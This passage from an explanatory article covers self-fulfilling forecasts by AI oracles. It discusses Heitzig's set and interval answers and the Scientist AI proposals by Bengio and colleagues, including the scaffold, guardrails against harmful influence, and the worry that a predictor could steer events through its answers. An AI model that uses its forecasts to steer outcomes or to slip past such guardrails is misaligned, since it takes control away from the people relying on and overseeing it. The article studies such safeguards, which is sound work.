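The oracle reports the smallest set that passes. It starts with no answer, adds the probability that results, works out the reactions to every part of the set so far, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the values only approach a limit, it adds the limit and continues. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists. Unlike the 1954 proofs, the theorem doesn't require a continuous reaction, because it relies only on the fact that a larger set has more parts and so at least as many possible reactions.

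The method therefore gives an answer even for the flood town, where no single forecast comes true. Suppose the town prepares for the highest risk it hears. If it hears no answer, it does nothing and the risk is 0.6. If it hears only 0.6, it builds a barrier and the risk is 0.05. If it hears only 0.05, it does nothing and the risk is 0.6 again. If it hears both values, it builds and the risk is 0.05. No other values appear, so the oracle reports 0.05 and 0.6. These are the risks with and without a barrier. A conditional forecast would give the same two figures, but it would also label which is which.

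In the startup example, the smallest set contains every value from 10 to about 26 per cent and a few isolated higher values, including 27, 31 and 40 per cent, the last of which is the figure for an oracle that declines to answer. The set leaves out 80 and 90 per cent because a founder who starts from no information and keeps updating ends up near 10 per cent. Heitzig also describes a wider set that must include every self-consistent figure. In this example, the wider set runs from 10 to 90 per cent.

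The choice between the two sets matters to the founder, who should go ahead only if her chance is at least 35 per cent. In the smaller set, only the value for silence is above 35 per cent, so she should stop. The wider set doesn't help her decide. A fixed rule removes the oracle's choice, but the designers still have to choose the rule, and Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

### From 6 to 10.5

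Checking every subset takes a lot of computation, since a set of 20 values has more than a million subsets. Heitzig shows that the problem is much simpler if the oracle may report only unbroken intervals and people react in a regular way. The interval then runs from the outcome when the oracle gives no information to the equilibrium that people would reach by starting from that outcome and asking the oracle repeatedly.

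For the company that earns 6 without a forecast, repeated asking gives 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5". This result depends on three assumptions:

- Profits must stay within fixed limits. Limits of 0 and 20 are enough, because after any forecast in that range the company earns between 4.2 and 16.2.
- A higher forecast must never lower the profit, and the reaction may not jump. The rule 4.2 + 0.6o satisfies both conditions.
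- Announcing a range must lead to a profit that some single forecast within the range could also have produced, or one that lies between two such profits.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's company rule covers only single forecasts, so the third assumption is an addition to their example. The assumption holds if investors act on the middle of the range. Told "6 to 10.5", they would behave as if the forecast were 8.25, and the company would earn 9.15. The assumption fails if the width of the range frightens investors and the profit drops to 5. It also fails in Heitzig's startup example, where uncertainty moves the chance of success back towards 40 per cent, and this is why the smallest set there has gaps.

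The lower end of the interval, 6, is the answer an erasure-trained oracle gives, and the upper end, 10.5, is the self-consistent answer. A lender who needs the company to earn at least 5 can go ahead, because every value in the interval is above 5. A lender who needs it to earn at least 9 learns much less, because 9 falls inside the interval.

The range "6 to 10.5" shows how the average profit depends on what people believe. Readers could easily mistake it for a margin of error, but it leaves out ordinary bad luck, such as a fire at the factory. The values in the range are not equally plausible, because the expected profit is at least 7.8 once investors have read any single forecast from it. An average of 6 applies only if they hear nothing.

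The method also requires knowing how people would react to every range the oracle might announce, but we can observe the outcome only for the range it does announce. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. Random erasures could show what happens when people get no answer, but the reactions to other ranges would still have to come from a model or deliberate experiments.

### Scientist AI and the world without its influence

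Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, aims to build AI systems that explain and predict events without pursuing goals of their own. Its 2025 and 2026 proposals treat the influence of predictions in nearly opposite ways.

The 2025 proposal *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests making predictions for an imagined world where the AI either doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. This is meant to keep the system from influencing events through self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes the result. A second copy of the system could then check each prediction and withhold it if publishing it would influence the world in ways that break ethical guidelines.

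Suppose the first copy predicts that 60 per cent of voters will turn out, and the second copy predicts that publishing this figure would reduce turnout to 50 per cent. The system would presumably withhold the forecast. This decision requires the second copy to predict how people will respond to a published answer, which is the problem the imagined world was supposed to avoid. The plan uses that prediction only to decide whether to publish. The check also concerns harm and not accuracy, so a forecast that changes events harmlessly would pass even if publication made it badly wrong.

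### A predictor that forecasts the effects of its own answers

The 2026 proposal by Bengio and colleagues separates the system into a predictor and a scaffold, an ordinary computer program that decides what to release. For each possible answer q, the predictor estimates Q(y | do(q)), the probability of an event y if the system releases q. The word "do" means that somebody sets the answer to q, which differs from learning that the system has chosen q. If we learned that a good forecaster had announced a high risk of flooding, we would suspect heavy rain, but setting the announced risk to 0.6 gives us no evidence about the weather and can only change how the town behaves.

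In this form, each question has a single best answer given the data, even when a forecast influences events. For the flood town, a well-trained predictor would report

- Q(flood | do(no answer)) = 0.6
- Q(flood | do(0.6)) = 0.05.

A town that saw both estimates would know the danger and the effect of the warning. The difficulty arises only when the scaffold has to choose one number to publish. Bengio and colleagues ask it to look for an answer that satisfies

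q = Q(y | do(q)),

which is the condition for a self-consistent answer. If several numbers satisfy it, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, which in the bank-run example would select 10 per cent.

If no number satisfies the condition, the scaffold can choose one that comes as close as possible. This works badly for the flood town. The closest forecasts are just above 0.15, because they lead the town to build and miss the resulting risk of 0.05 by only about 0.1, while a forecast of 0.6 misses by 0.55. But if the system slightly underestimated the threshold at which the town builds, its forecast would fall below the actual threshold and leave the town unprotected. A forecast of 0.6 leaves a large margin for such mistakes.

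A final check, called a guardrail, compares releasing the answer with releasing nothing. It measures harm in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the harm. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 5 per cent without a forecast and 10 per cent after the self-consistent forecast of 10 per cent. Releasing the forecast then raises the log-odds by about 0.75. If the designers set the limit at 0.5, the system withholds the forecast even though it would have been accurate.

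The 2025 plan publishes a figure for a world without the AI's influence and checks that influence separately. The 2026 plan includes the influence in the published figure and judges harm by comparison with a world without the answer.

Bengio and colleagues consider this safe because the predictor learns only from a fixed set of data. Nobody may reward it, adjust it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of its released answers. If those effects later appear in new data, they may be used only as ordinary observations in a later training run.

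For the object that moves left and right, the paper also describes a symmetry that such a predictor should have. Its forecasts on one side of the starting point must mirror those on the other, so it can't steer the object towards a place 50 steps to the right. The paper acknowledges that the predictor could still keep the object near the starting point, so the symmetry doesn't prevent all steering.

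A predictor trained this way gets little direct experience of how people respond to its answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations where forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is uncertain whether lessons from such situations would carry over to a stock market or an election. The proposal is also theoretical, and its mathematical safety guarantee depends on the assumptions that dangerous predictors are rare and that training doesn't favour them. Bengio and colleagues defend both assumptions with informal arguments, not experiments.

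The guardrail assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice, which is often false for a flood warning. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. Small effects can also add up. If each of 100 released answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, every one would pass a limit of 0.5, but if the effects simply added together, the chance of the disaster would rise from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a second limit on the total effect of all the answers, but leave the method of enforcing it to future work.

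Heitzig proposes his sets as a way to remove the scaffold's remaining freedom to choose, since a fixed rule determines the whole set. His method doesn't fit the scaffold exactly, because it produces many numbers where the scaffold releases one. A range may be more useful inside the guardrail. If the estimated chance of harm after a release were 1 to 8 per cent and the limit were 5 per cent, the system could pass the decision to a person instead of relying on a single estimate that happened to fall below the limit.
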